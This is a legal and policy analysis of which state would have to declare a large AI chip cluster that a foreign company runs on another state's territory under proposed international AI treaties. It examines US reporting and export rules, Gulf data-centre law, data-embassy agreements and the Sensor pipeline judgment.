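The draft's other tools for finding such a cluster are weaker than a register. Article X encourages parties to help one another detect dangerous AI activities in non-party countries but does not require it. Sales records would be more useful. The appendix proposes collecting several years of them from chipmakers and server companies, so the state where those firms are based could trace many of the chips even if neither A nor B declared them. Monitors would also follow each newly made chip from the factory until its installation in a declared cluster, so the Technical Body would know about a shipment to B before B filed anything.

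Under Article I, only parties may "own or operate" AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Only states can be parties, so a literal reading would bar private companies from owning or operating them. "Parties" therefore presumably includes companies that belong to a party state or are based in one. If a company from party A owns a cluster in non-party B, the cluster would be allowed under a nationality test but not under a location test, and the draft does not specify which applies.

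In the reverse case, where a company from a non-party state has a cluster in a party state, the host state declares the cluster because it has joined the treaty and the cluster is on its territory. Whether the foreign company may keep the cluster is less clear, because Article I denies non-parties access to such chips. In their notes on Article VI, however, Scher and colleagues accept that customers in non-party states could still rent chips in party states over the internet, since those chips would be monitored. They mention banning such rentals as a possible extra step. A foreign company that rents chips would therefore be in a safer position than one that owns them.

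### Two earlier drafts

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an earlier version of the same text, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, the same deadlines and nearly the same wording on jurisdiction, so it leaves the same question open. The later version requires approval for transfers, while this one would only give the treaty body 14 days' notice and a chance to observe.

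The versions differ more in their institutions. The online version would create an International Superintelligence Agency, whose fifteen-member Executive Council would decide most matters by majority. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold five seats, and other parties would be elected to the rest. A host such as the UAE could win a seat and vote on the meaning of "their" clusters, and the United States could not block the decision alone.

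One change between the versions matters for foreign-run clusters. The notes from If Anyone Builds It allow a large data centre to stay in place if "the domestic government and the ISIA" (the agency) oversee it. "Domestic government" most naturally means the government of the country where the data centre stands, which is B. In the November 2025 version, "the relevant parties" would provide the oversight, and A could claim to be one of them. The wording probably changed because the new design has states, rather than an international agency, do most of the monitoring. The change does not show that the drafters had reconsidered who should declare clusters abroad.

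*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) took a simpler approach two years earlier. It would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. A single sentence in Article V would have each party "self-report" to international authorities the amount and locations of advanced hardware held in large concentrations. It gives no number for "large", sets no deadline and doesn't specify whose hardware counts.

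"Self-report" could mean that each state reports the hardware on its territory or the hardware its companies hold anywhere. In the running example, B could report the cluster because it is on B's territory, and A could report it because it belongs to A's company. Each could also leave the reporting to the other without clearly breaking the text.

Other clauses in Miotti's draft fit better with declaration by the host state. The parties would negotiate a protocol for independent evaluators to investigate "within their borders", so B would admit them to the cluster. The draft defines a whistleblower as someone who reports dangerous AI development to the state where it takes place or to a trusted international agency. An American engineer at a cluster in Abu Dhabi would qualify by reporting to the Emirati authorities, but not by reporting only to Washington. The parties would also regulate developers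 who act "under said State Party's jurisdiction", which leaves room for A to regulate its company's conduct abroad but does not require A to report the hardware.

### Proposals that check companies, chips or governments

Some proposals for verifying AI agreements would check something other than a national list of sites, which would change the question of which state must declare a cluster. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* recommends that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. According to a newsletter version of the article, the inspectors would have physical access and could read company communications, work logs, code and "compute telemetry", the data a company's systems record about how its chips are used.

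This kind of inspection is tied to the company, so it favours the home state. Chinese inspectors at OpenAI's offices in the United States might see the company's computing jobs on Stargate UAE without visiting Abu Dhabi. They would probably see less of what other tenants did with chips in the same building, and the Emirati government, which is not part of the arrangement, could refuse them entry to the site. A state that wanted a complete count of the chips there would still need the cooperation of the host state or the owner.

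The MIRI draft has a similar feature in one of the stages before the full agreement. The United States and China would send each other confidential yearly disclosures about "high-consequence AI systems", including the hardware that runs them and the data centres' locations and capacities. Because these disclosures are organised around AI systems, the American one would presumably include a site in the Gulf if an American company's most advanced model ran there. The UAE would take no part in the exchange. The register in the final agreement is organised around chips, so the same site would then appear mainly on the host's list.

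Checks on individual chips could reduce the home state's dependence on the host. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses two ways to confirm where chips are. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to ensure that none leave. Governments could start this at once, but it requires physical access. Alternatively, a mechanism on each chip could attest to its location remotely. A might then confirm through its own company that the chips were still in B, without sending anyone there. Scher and colleagues caution that remote methods are immature and that owners could decline to install the necessary firmware, the software built into a chip.

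*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts a national regulator, which has legal authority over domestic entities but "limited reach beyond its borders", with a treaty body, which would have authority to inspect across all the states that signed. For the cluster in B, A's regulator could question the parent company, and a treaty body could inspect the cluster if B had joined. The paper also considers agreements between two states, such as the United States and an allied partner, with reciprocal verification. A US–UAE agreement of that type could name Stargate UAE and specify who must declare it, without setting a general rule for every cluster abroad.

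*International governance of civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, proposes jurisdictional certification, in which an international process would assess states rather than firms. In the example, assessors would judge whether B adequately regulates the AI activity in its jurisdiction, including the cluster, whoever owned it. B would have a reason to know what the subsidiary was running, because it could lose its certificate if it supervised the cluster poorly.

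A certification standard would still have to specify what falls under each state's jurisdiction. If it covered only activity on a state's territory, A could keep its certificate however carelessly its companies behaved in B. If it also covered companies' conduct abroad, A would need to collect reports from them about clusters that its inspectors could not enter. Certifying B would produce a list of clusters only if the standard required one.

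## Can a state make its companies report clusters they run abroad?

Nationality jurisdiction allows a state to order its own companies to report the clusters they run abroad. The United States has come close to giving such an order. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers most American export controls, proposed that American companies notify it of their largest clusters, but it never issued a final rule. Since then the US government has instead based its jurisdiction on the American chips inside foreign data centres.

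### The reporting rule of 2024

The proposal carried out Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required the Commerce Secretary to collect reports from companies developing powerful AI models and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The cluster reports had to cover its existence, location and total computing power. The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess the American industrial base. BIS began with a mandatory survey of known developers in January 2024. The proposed rule, published on 11 September (Federal Register, 2024), would have turned that single survey into a standing duty to report.

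Each quarter, a company would have had to email BIS if it had carried out an "applicable activity" or planned to do so within six months. The two applicable activities were a training run of more than 10^26 operations and "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster above a certain size. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. According to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), failure to report could have brought a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. BIS thought that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds.

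To count, a cluster needed networking of more than 300 gigabits per second between its machines and a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second for AI training. The executive order had set the networking figure at 100. The speed threshold converts into chips through the rating that export regulators use, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the H100 a TPP of 15,832. With 16-bit numbers, a common choice for training, that means:

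15,832 ÷ 16 ≈ 990 trillion operations per second, or 9.9 × 10^14

10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s

The running example's cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have fallen about 1% short of the 2024 American rule's reporting threshold. The first phase of Stargate UAE, which Epoch AI estimates at 253,000 H100-equivalents, would have been two and a half times the threshold. The MIRI draft treaty would register clusters as small as about 1/6,300 of that threshold, so a government that collected reports only on clusters above it could not have completed the treaty's register.

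BIS could still have learned about the example cluster from its users. The cluster would complete 10^26 operations in about 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed, or in about five weeks at a more realistic third of that speed. An American company that trained a frontier model there would have had to notify BIS of the training run, even though no one had to report the hardware.

### Branches, subsidiaries and possession

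The duty fell on "covered U.S. persons". An organisation was covered if it was "organized under the laws of the United States", which is the incorporation test of *Barcelona Traction*. The definition expressly included foreign branches, so an American company that ran a large cluster in state B through a branch would have had to report it.

A subsidiary incorporated in B does not meet the definition, even if an American company owns all of it. The parent does, and it must report the cluster if it has itself acquired, developed or come into possession of it. If the parent orders the chips from Nvidia and passes them to the subsidiary, it has acquired them and must file a notice. If the subsidiary places the order, pays and takes title, the parent can argue that it owns shares in a company and has not acquired a cluster. The parent might still have "developed" the cluster, since its engineers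 probably designed the system, but the rule does not define developing a cluster.

The meaning of "coming into possession" is even less certain. The subsidiary's staff hold the keys to the building, but engineers at the parent may hold the administrator passwords and schedule every job, so either company might be said to possess the cluster. BIS could have written "owned or controlled by", as American sanctions on Iran do, but it did not, and its notice does not discuss subsidiaries. A parent would have had a respectable legal argument that it did not need to report.

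A company that possessed chips without owning them could also have had to report them. If Oracle operated the chips at Stargate UAE through a branch, it might have possessed them, and so had to file a notice, even though G42 held the title. An American owner and an American operator of the same cluster might both have had to file, and BIS would then have had to match the two notices to avoid counting the chips twice.

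The table applies the definition to clusters above the size threshold.

| Arrangement | Notice under the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|
| A US company's branch in B buys and runs the cluster | Yes, from the company |
| A US company buys the chips and gives them to its subsidiary in B | Yes, from the parent, as the buyer |
| The subsidiary in B buys and runs the cluster itself | None from the subsidiary; uncertain for the parent |
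| A US company makes a run above 10^26 operations on another company's cluster in B | Yes for the run; for the cluster only if the company came into possession of it |
| A foreign company's branch runs a cluster in the United States | None from the company |

The last row is surprising because the cluster is on American soil. The definition covers any "person (individual)" located in the United States, and the word in brackets excludes a foreign company that operates there through a branch. G42 would not have had to report a cluster it ran in Texas through a branch, but a subsidiary incorporated in Delaware would have. The proposal would have missed some clusters that the United States would have to declare as a host state.

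### What the reports would have contained

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report each cluster's location, but the proposed rule did not clearly do so. It listed four topics that BIS's follow-up questions had to address, and all four concerned models: training plans and security, ownership of the model weights, safety tests, and other risks. The list was open-ended, so BIS could also have asked where the chips were. But a company that answered only questions on the listed topics could have reported a cluster without revealing which country the cluster was in.

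The order covered anyone who "possessed" a cluster, while the rule covered "coming into possession" of one, so the notices would have recorded new clusters better than existing ones. A company with nothing new to report had to confirm this for seven quarters and could then stop filing, even if its cluster was still running. Selling or dismantling a cluster was not an applicable activity, so it did not itself require a notice. After a few years, a list compiled from the notices alone would probably have included clusters that no longer existed. A treaty register would need regular updates to avoid this.

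The government would also have had difficulty passing the reports on to an international body. BIS promised to treat them as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids disclosure unless the president determines that withholding the information would be contrary to the national defence. The United States would have needed that determination, or a law implementing the treaty, to use the reports to declare clusters.

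President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The Defense Production Act still lets the president require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so a later administration could restart the programme. But it would have to show that a cluster in Abu Dhabi or Johor matters to an assessment of the American industrial base.

### Making a parent produce what its subsidiary holds

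A government can require a parent company to hand over its subsidiary's information without claiming authority over the subsidiary. The best-known American example is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. Congress passed it after a federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016 that a warrant did not reach emails on the company's servers in Dublin.

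The phrase comes from the ordinary rules on evidence in American lawsuits, and courts read "control" in two ways. Some require the parent to have a legal right to obtain the document from the subsidiary. Others accept a practical ability to obtain it, for example because the two companies share files and managers. A parent that owns every share and appoints every director probably has control under either reading, so a US court could order it to produce the subsidiary's purchase records, network plans and chip serial numbers.

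In a joint venture the answer depends more on the contracts. An American company with 40% of the shares may have no legal right to the venture's records, though its engineers may see them every day. A tenant usually has less access to the operator's records. A court could order OpenAI to produce its own contracts and job logs for Stargate UAE, but probably not G42's inventory.

The CLOUD Act is a useful model for drafting a reporting law, though it does not itself provide a way to list clusters. It applies to communications and cloud providers, and it concerns the contents of customers' communications and records about those customers, which investigators must seek through legal process. A reporting law modeled on it could require an American company to report every large cluster about which it has information in its possession, custody or control. The parent would then report the subsidiary's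 cluster, whoever had ordered the chips.

Such an order takes effect in A, where the parent is, so it does not break the rule against enforcing law on another state's territory. The parent could still face conflicting obligations if B's law prohibited the subsidiary from releasing the records.

### Following the chips

American export law uses a different connection, the goods themselves. The Export Administration Regulations apply to American goods wherever they are, and to many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan to Nvidia's designs therefore remain subject to US rules after they reach a data centre in B. Sending them to another country is a "reexport", and passing them to another company in B is an "in-country transfer". Either may need BIS's permission, whoever holds the chips.

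This gives the United States a way to reach a cluster that has no American owner or operator. Its basis in international law is weaker than that of rules for a state's own companies, because the origin of goods is not among Ryngaert's five grounds of jurisdiction. In practice, the rules work partly because buyers want more chips, and a data centre that ignores a condition on its first shipment may not receive another.

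BIS can attach conditions to an export licence, including a duty to report. In 2024 it set up a validated end-user programme for data centres. Once BIS had approved an operator, suppliers no longer needed a licence for each shipment to it. In return, the operator accepted reporting duties and on-site reviews by US officials. Because the operator had agreed to the reviews, the programme went further than a reporting law could, but that agreement did not settle whether the host government consented.

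The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued on 15 January 2025, would have extended this approach to most of the world. It divided countries into three tiers. Close allies faced few limits, arms-embargoed countries such as China could not receive advanced chips, and most other countries faced caps on how many they could receive. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, those caps could rise if providers met security standards and agreed to stringent reporting rules, or if their government reached an understanding with Washington. A customer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

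The companies' main duties would have begun on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced two days earlier that it was rescinding the rule. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The bureau sent its first proposed replacement to other agencies for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March without giving a reason, according to Business Today's *US withdraws proposed rule on global AI chip exports* (2026). A former official told Freifeld (2026), a Reuters reporter, that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration.

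In the meantime, the government set terms in individual licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. At the TPP ratings the National Law Review lists, that is about 119,000 H100-equivalents each. The department did not publish the detailed terms, and American law treats licensing information as confidential. So the government may already hold regular reports on large Emirati and Saudi clusters that it could not simply forward to a treaty body.

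### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS replaced the diffusion rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The rule also abolished the validated end-user programme for data centres.

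Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The National Law Review equates this to 758 H100s, or 95 servers. That is about 130 times smaller than the 2024 cluster threshold, but it counts only the computing these customers receive, so suppliers can equip a cluster of any size without this licence if it serves only American and Emirati customers.

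The rule gives the US government information about companies over which it has no nationality jurisdiction. A chip supplier must obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them, and be able to show that evidence to BIS. If the data centre refuses, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. In the running example, a company in B with no American owners would have to disclose its customer checks to its supplier or risk losing its chips.

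The duties continue after delivery. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), if a data centre later begins to serve a restricted company above the threshold, that change needs BIS's permission even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original sale. Some host governments have accepted this, including Malaysia, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

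Another part of the rule is closer to a home-state register. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. An exception covers recipients that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, provided that someone files reports. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the deadline as the first business day of the month after each transaction. Its summary puts the duty to report on the recipient, but its fuller account puts it on the exporter, as does Morrison Foerster.

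This exception avoids the main weakness of the 2024 proposal. A US company's subsidiary in Malaysia counts as American because of its parent, so BIS learns about its chips wherever the subsidiary is incorporated. But the reports cover shipments, so BIS would have to add them up by site to find a cluster. They also cover only five countries, none in the Gulf.

The UAE's position is less clear. Because it is a member of group A:5, exports of these chips to it would ordinarily need no licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule requires licences for the UAE again, except where every party to the transaction is on a preapproved list. BIS's summary names only the other five countries, as do Katten and Morrison Foerster, so Holland & Knight's reading needs checking against the full regulation. If it is right, BIS can still attach reporting conditions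 to chips for Emirati sites when any party to the transaction is not on the list.

Many other countries require no licence, so BIS has nothing to attach a condition to. Before November, chips needed a licence in about 40 countries, and in any country if the buyer belonged to a Chinese or similarly restricted group, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). An American company's cluster in Germany, for instance, could grow very large without appearing in licensing records or the monthly reports.

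The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought a new law was necessary. A court could take this as evidence that the agency lacked the power it now claims.

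### Tracking where the chips are

Congress may soon require a way to get some of this information from the chips themselves. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require security mechanisms on exported advanced chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations, or signals that can be used to work out a chip's location. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the department a year to impose the requirement.

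These options differ in how much they require of B. A company can attest to a chip's location from its office in A. Location signals can cross a border without an official crossing it, but an audit by American officials in the data hall would need B's consent. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, and Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an operator who knows the date can move chips before the auditors arrive.

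The chip industry's trade association, of which Nvidia is a member, told Congress in March that tracking was untested and might be infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. He had nothing in writing, but Nvidia has since supported his account by announcing on 30 November that it would require "neocloud" customers (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt software that can locate processors for US government audits.

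Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Act was not yet law. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China and limit Chinese companies' remote access to chips in other countries. According to MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips*, a January version exempted "trusted" American companies that shipped chips abroad under US control. If Congress kept that exemption, American operators might need fewer licences, which would give BIS fewer chances to impose reporting conditions on them.

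### China and the European Union

Neither China nor the EU appears to have a law that makes its companies report AI clusters in other countries. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The duty applies to any developer that offers the model in the EU, whatever its nationality. The EU also collects energy data from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, but only from those on its territory. A French company that trained a model in Abu Dhabi might have to notify the Commission of the model, but no EU rule would require it to report the cluster.

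China's rules on outbound investment come closer to requiring such reports. Under its planning agency's 2017 measures, companies must file their foreign investments with the government or obtain its approval. They must also report non-sensitive projects of $300 million or more carried out through foreign companies they control. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost billions of dollars, so a Chinese parent would probably have to report the project before its subsidiary built the cluster. The Chinese government would learn the investment's cost and location, but not necessarily the number of chips or the speed of the links between them. It could still reach subsidiaries more easily than BIS could have under the 2024 proposal, because the Chinese measures apply to foreign companies that Chinese investors control.

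### What reports can establish without a visit

A parent company with full control of its subsidiary can probably supply everything the MIRI draft's register requires, including the chips' serial numbers. State A could therefore prepare a complete declaration of the cluster in State B without sending anyone there, but it would find it harder to check that the declaration was accurate.

A could find some errors by checking the company's report against other records. If the company reported 200,000 H100-equivalents and its suppliers' records showed 253,000 going to the same site, A would know that 53,000 were missing from the report. The missing chips might be spares or still in boxes, or the company might have sold them or moved them to a second site. A could question the company and its suppliers and compare their answers, and under American law a deliberately false statement to the government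 is a crime. Location software would narrow the possibilities if the missing chips were still switched on and their owner had not tampered with the software.

These checks depend on American suppliers, so they would not reveal Chinese-made chips that the operator had added to the cluster. A chip's location also would not show whether fast links made it part of the cluster. The parent could send network diagrams, but a company that wanted to stay below a threshold could send diagrams showing the hall before its engineers connected the last cables. Only a visit to the building in B would confirm which chips are there and how they are connected.

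## What can the host state demand, waive or block?

Only the host state can authorise that visit. State B also controls access to the land, business licence, cooling water and very large electricity supply that the cluster needs. Trowers & Hamlins, a law firm that advises on Emirati data centres, lists land rights, water supply and grid connection agreements among the matters that developers must settle. B can attach conditions to such approvals, whether the operator is a branch, a subsidiary or a local company. It could, for example, refuse to connect a building to the grid until the operator hands over a list of its chips. B therefore has the clearest claim to declare the cluster, although Gulf governments appear to have made little use of these powers to count chips.

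### What Gulf law makes operators report

Saudi Arabia comes closest to having a register. Its communications regulator, CST, announced that its Data Center Services Regulations would apply from 1 January 2024 to every company providing data-centre services in the kingdom. Providers must register each data centre and renew the registration every three years, according to Pinsent Masons' *New regulations reflect Saudi Arabia's push to build regional data centre hub*. CST sorts the facilities into four categories by scale, technical capacity and level of compliance, according to Mondaq's *Navigating the regulatory, financing and ESG landscape for data centres*.

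The Saudi government should therefore know where commercial data centres are and roughly how large they are. Neither account mentions a duty to report the number of chips or the speed of the links between them. AI hardware changes roughly every 12 to 18 months, according to BCLP's *The Gulf Data Centre Opportunity and Legal Landscape in the GCC* (2026), so an operator could replace its chips twice in the three years between renewals. The MIRI draft treaty would require an update at least every 90 days.

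The Saudi rules might also miss a cluster that a company builds for its own use, because only service providers have to register. If Humain rented a building to xAI at their planned 500 MW site, Humain would have to register it. But if xAI owned the building and trained only its own models there, it could argue that it provided no service to anyone. Separate cloud-computing rules, in force since October 2023 according to Digital Policy Alert, would not necessarily cover such a cluster. Al Tamimi & Company's *Korean IT Expansion in Saudi Arabia* points out that the owner of a data centre is not a cloud provider unless it also sells cloud services. CST may also exempt companies behind "mega infrastructure projects" from the provisional cloud registration requirements, and a treaty body would be especially interested in projects of that size.

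The UAE regulates data centres through several layers of law, but neither Trowers & Hamlins nor BCLP mentions a duty to report computing capacity when describing them. Some operators must follow rules on critical information infrastructure, which can require them to keep data in the country and make security notifications. In June 2026 the government approved a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which could one day run a register. For now its announced mandate mainly concerns federal bodies, and Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* cautions against assuming it has powers over private companies.

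Two of the UAE's free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), have their own commercial law and courts on the English model. An American operator might set up its subsidiary in ADGM because its lawyers know that kind of law. Federal legislation still applies in these zones, except for civil and commercial legislation, according to WAM's *UAE Government issues Federal Decree-Law regarding financial free zones* (2026). However, a federal civil or commercial provision applies if it expressly covers the zones or if the zone's own legislation adopts it.

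A federal duty to report clusters would probably apply to an ADGM company automatically if the government framed it as a security measure. If the government put the duty in a commercial statute, it would be safer to name the zones explicitly. Neither choice affects the UAE's position under a treaty. ADGM is not a state and its land is Emirati territory, so the UAE would be the host state of a cluster there. An ADGM subsidiary would presumably also count as an Emirati company.

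BCLP mentions Qatar's national development plan as one reason for the demand for data centres, but it discusses only the law of the UAE and Saudi Arabia. It describes no Qatari reporting duty, but this is weak evidence that Qatar has none.

A Gulf state that joined a treaty like the MIRI draft would probably need a new law or new licence conditions to complete its register. Until then it could ask its own companies for information, though a company such as G42 might not know the details of chips that a foreign tenant owned.

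### Data embassies

A host state can also waive some of its powers. Governments have done this for data embassies, where a host state agrees to let another state's law apply to servers on its territory. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg. According to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Estonia wanted a separate treaty because it was unclear whether the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects embassies, would cover servers.

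Estonia and Luxembourg signed their agreement on 20 June 2017, and the full text is in the bill to approve it, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017). Luxembourg leases Estonia a dedicated space in a data centre, and Estonia owns the equipment inside. No Luxembourg official may enter without the approval of Estonia's representative, although approval is presumed in a fire or similar emergency. Luxembourg may not search the space or seize the equipment, and it must treat the stored data as Estonian state archives.

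Luxembourg kept much of its authority over the data centre. The government's explanatory note states that the centre is not legally an embassy and that nobody working there gains personal immunity. Luxembourg law still applies as a supplement to international and EU law. Either state can end the agreement on 24 months' notice, and no clause transfers territory. Luxembourg's Chambre des Députés voted for the bill in November 2017, and Monaco opened a similar centre in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

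If Estonia installed a large AI cluster in its space in Luxembourg, a treaty that assigned the duty to declare by territory would require Luxembourg to declare it, because the building is still on Luxembourg's soil. Luxembourg could probably do so without going inside, since under the agreement the two countries' authorities decide together which equipment Estonia uses. But it would need Estonia's consent to show the cluster to inspectors, so it would have given up the power that makes a host state's declaration easy to check.

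Luxembourg would still have legal arguments against an undeclared cluster. The agreement covers equipment for storing data, so a training cluster would arguably fall outside its purpose. It also forbids any use of the premises incompatible with other rules of international law. If both states had joined a declaration treaty, Luxembourg could argue that hiding a cluster there broke this rule and take the dispute to arbitration.

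Bahrain passed a general law instead of negotiating with one country. *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018*, in the translation published by Bahrain's Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission, places a foreign customer's content in a Bahraini data centre under the exclusive jurisdiction of the customer's home state. This applies only to foreign states and data centres that Bahrain's Council of Ministers has designated. The home state's courts can order the cloud provider to disclose or preserve the content. The provider must send a copy of the order to Bahrain's attorney general, and Bahraini authorities must enforce a final order if the foreign court or authority asks them to. The version of the decree from Bahrain's Ministry of Legal Affairs includes amendments up to July 2024.

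"Customer content" includes software, data and the "computational results" that a customer obtains from the service. A trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, would probably count as computational results. Chips, buildings and power supplies are not content, so Bahrain keeps its jurisdiction over them. If Bahrain had designated the United States, and an American developer trained a model on rented chips in a designated data centre, American authorities would have jurisdiction over the weights and Bahrain would declare the cluster.

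Two of the decree's definitions limit how much it would help the companies in the running example. A customer must exist under foreign law, so a parent company in A could qualify but its Bahraini subsidiary could not. The provider must also offer cloud services to the public, which excludes a cluster that a company keeps for its own use.

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would go further. CST published it for consultation from 14 April to 14 May 2025, as Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* reports. A "hub" would be a whole data centre in Saudi Arabia or a physically isolated section of one, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes three classes:

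- A Private Hub, which only a foreign government, the "guest country", would operate.
- An Extended Hub, where an authorised company would serve itself or others under the guest country's laws.
- A Virtual Hub, where a local provider would run the equipment while a foreign state had jurisdiction.

The Saudi government had not enacted the draft by May 2026, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. It had also deferred the choice of regulator, as CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* notes.

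The Extended Hub class best fits a foreign-run AI cluster. If Saudi Arabia accepted the United States as a guest country and authorised xAI as an operator, American law would apply inside the hub. Saudi Arabia could then argue that the cluster was not "within their jurisdiction", the phrase used in the MIRI draft, because it had handed its jurisdiction over the hub to the United States. The United States could reply that the hub was still on Saudi territory and that Saudi Arabia could withdraw the privilege. A treaty could prevent this dispute by stating that a hosting agreement does not change which state must declare the cluster.

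The UAE has a company framework and early diplomacy on data embassies, but apparently no general statute. G42 launched its Digital Embassies programme in January 2026. The programme depends on agreements between governments that would settle in advance whose law governs the data and systems, according to WAM's *G42 Introduces Digital Embassies, Greenshield to make AI sovereignty portable* (2026). The day before the launch, India and the UAE agreed to explore digital embassies. India's foreign secretary said the two countries might still have to work out a regulatory framework, according to LatestLY's *India, UAE to Explore Possibility of Establishing 'Digital Embassies'*.

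G42 compares sovereignty under its scheme to a flag that travels with a workload. This approach suits data, which can move between countries in minutes, but it would be a poor basis for a register of clusters. A data hall in Abu Dhabi might run jobs for five governments in a day, and the state responsible for declaring its chips would change with each job.

The table applies two possible treaty rules to a cluster inside each kind of centre. The first requires the host state to declare the cluster, and the second puts that duty on the state of nationality of whoever runs the machines.

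| Scheme | Status in late 2026 | What the host gives up | Declares under a territorial rule | Declares under an operator rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia–Luxembourg agreement | Approved in 2017 | Entry, search and seizure | Luxembourg | Estonia |
| Bahrain's 2018 decree | In force for designated states and centres | Jurisdiction over customers' content | Bahrain | The cloud provider's home state |
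| Saudi Private Hub | Draft | Application of its own law to the guest's data | Saudi Arabia | The guest country |
| Saudi Extended Hub | Draft | The same | Saudi Arabia | The operating company's home state |
| Saudi Virtual Hub | Draft | The same | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia |
| UAE digital embassies | Company framework; talks with India | Depends on each agreement | UAE | Depends on the operator |

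### The pipeline dispute and the *Sensor* judgment

A host state can also resist a home state's rules. The best-known clash began after Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981. The United States blamed the Soviet Union and restricted exports of equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. In June 1982 it extended the restrictions to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, or that made equipment under American licences.

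West European governments wanted the gas and rejected the American claim to authority over companies in their countries. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors. Britain forbade several firms to comply with the ban. When Dresser France obeyed the French order, the United States cut off its access to American goods. President Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982.

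A Dutch court considered the legal question during the dispute. A French company had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, from Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent. The delivery terms listed the Soviet Union, according to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*. Sensor said the American ban prevented it from delivering, and the buyer sued.

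In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), the District Court at The Hague considered and rejected three grounds for the American rule. Nationality failed because Sensor was a Dutch company. The court relied on a 1956 treaty in which the Netherlands and the United States each accepted that a company formed under the other's law had the other's nationality. The protective principle, which allows a state to act against threats to its own security, did not cover this foreign-policy measure. The effects doctrine failed because shipping geophones from the Netherlands to the Soviet Union had no direct effect on American territory. The court ordered Sensor to deliver the geophones.

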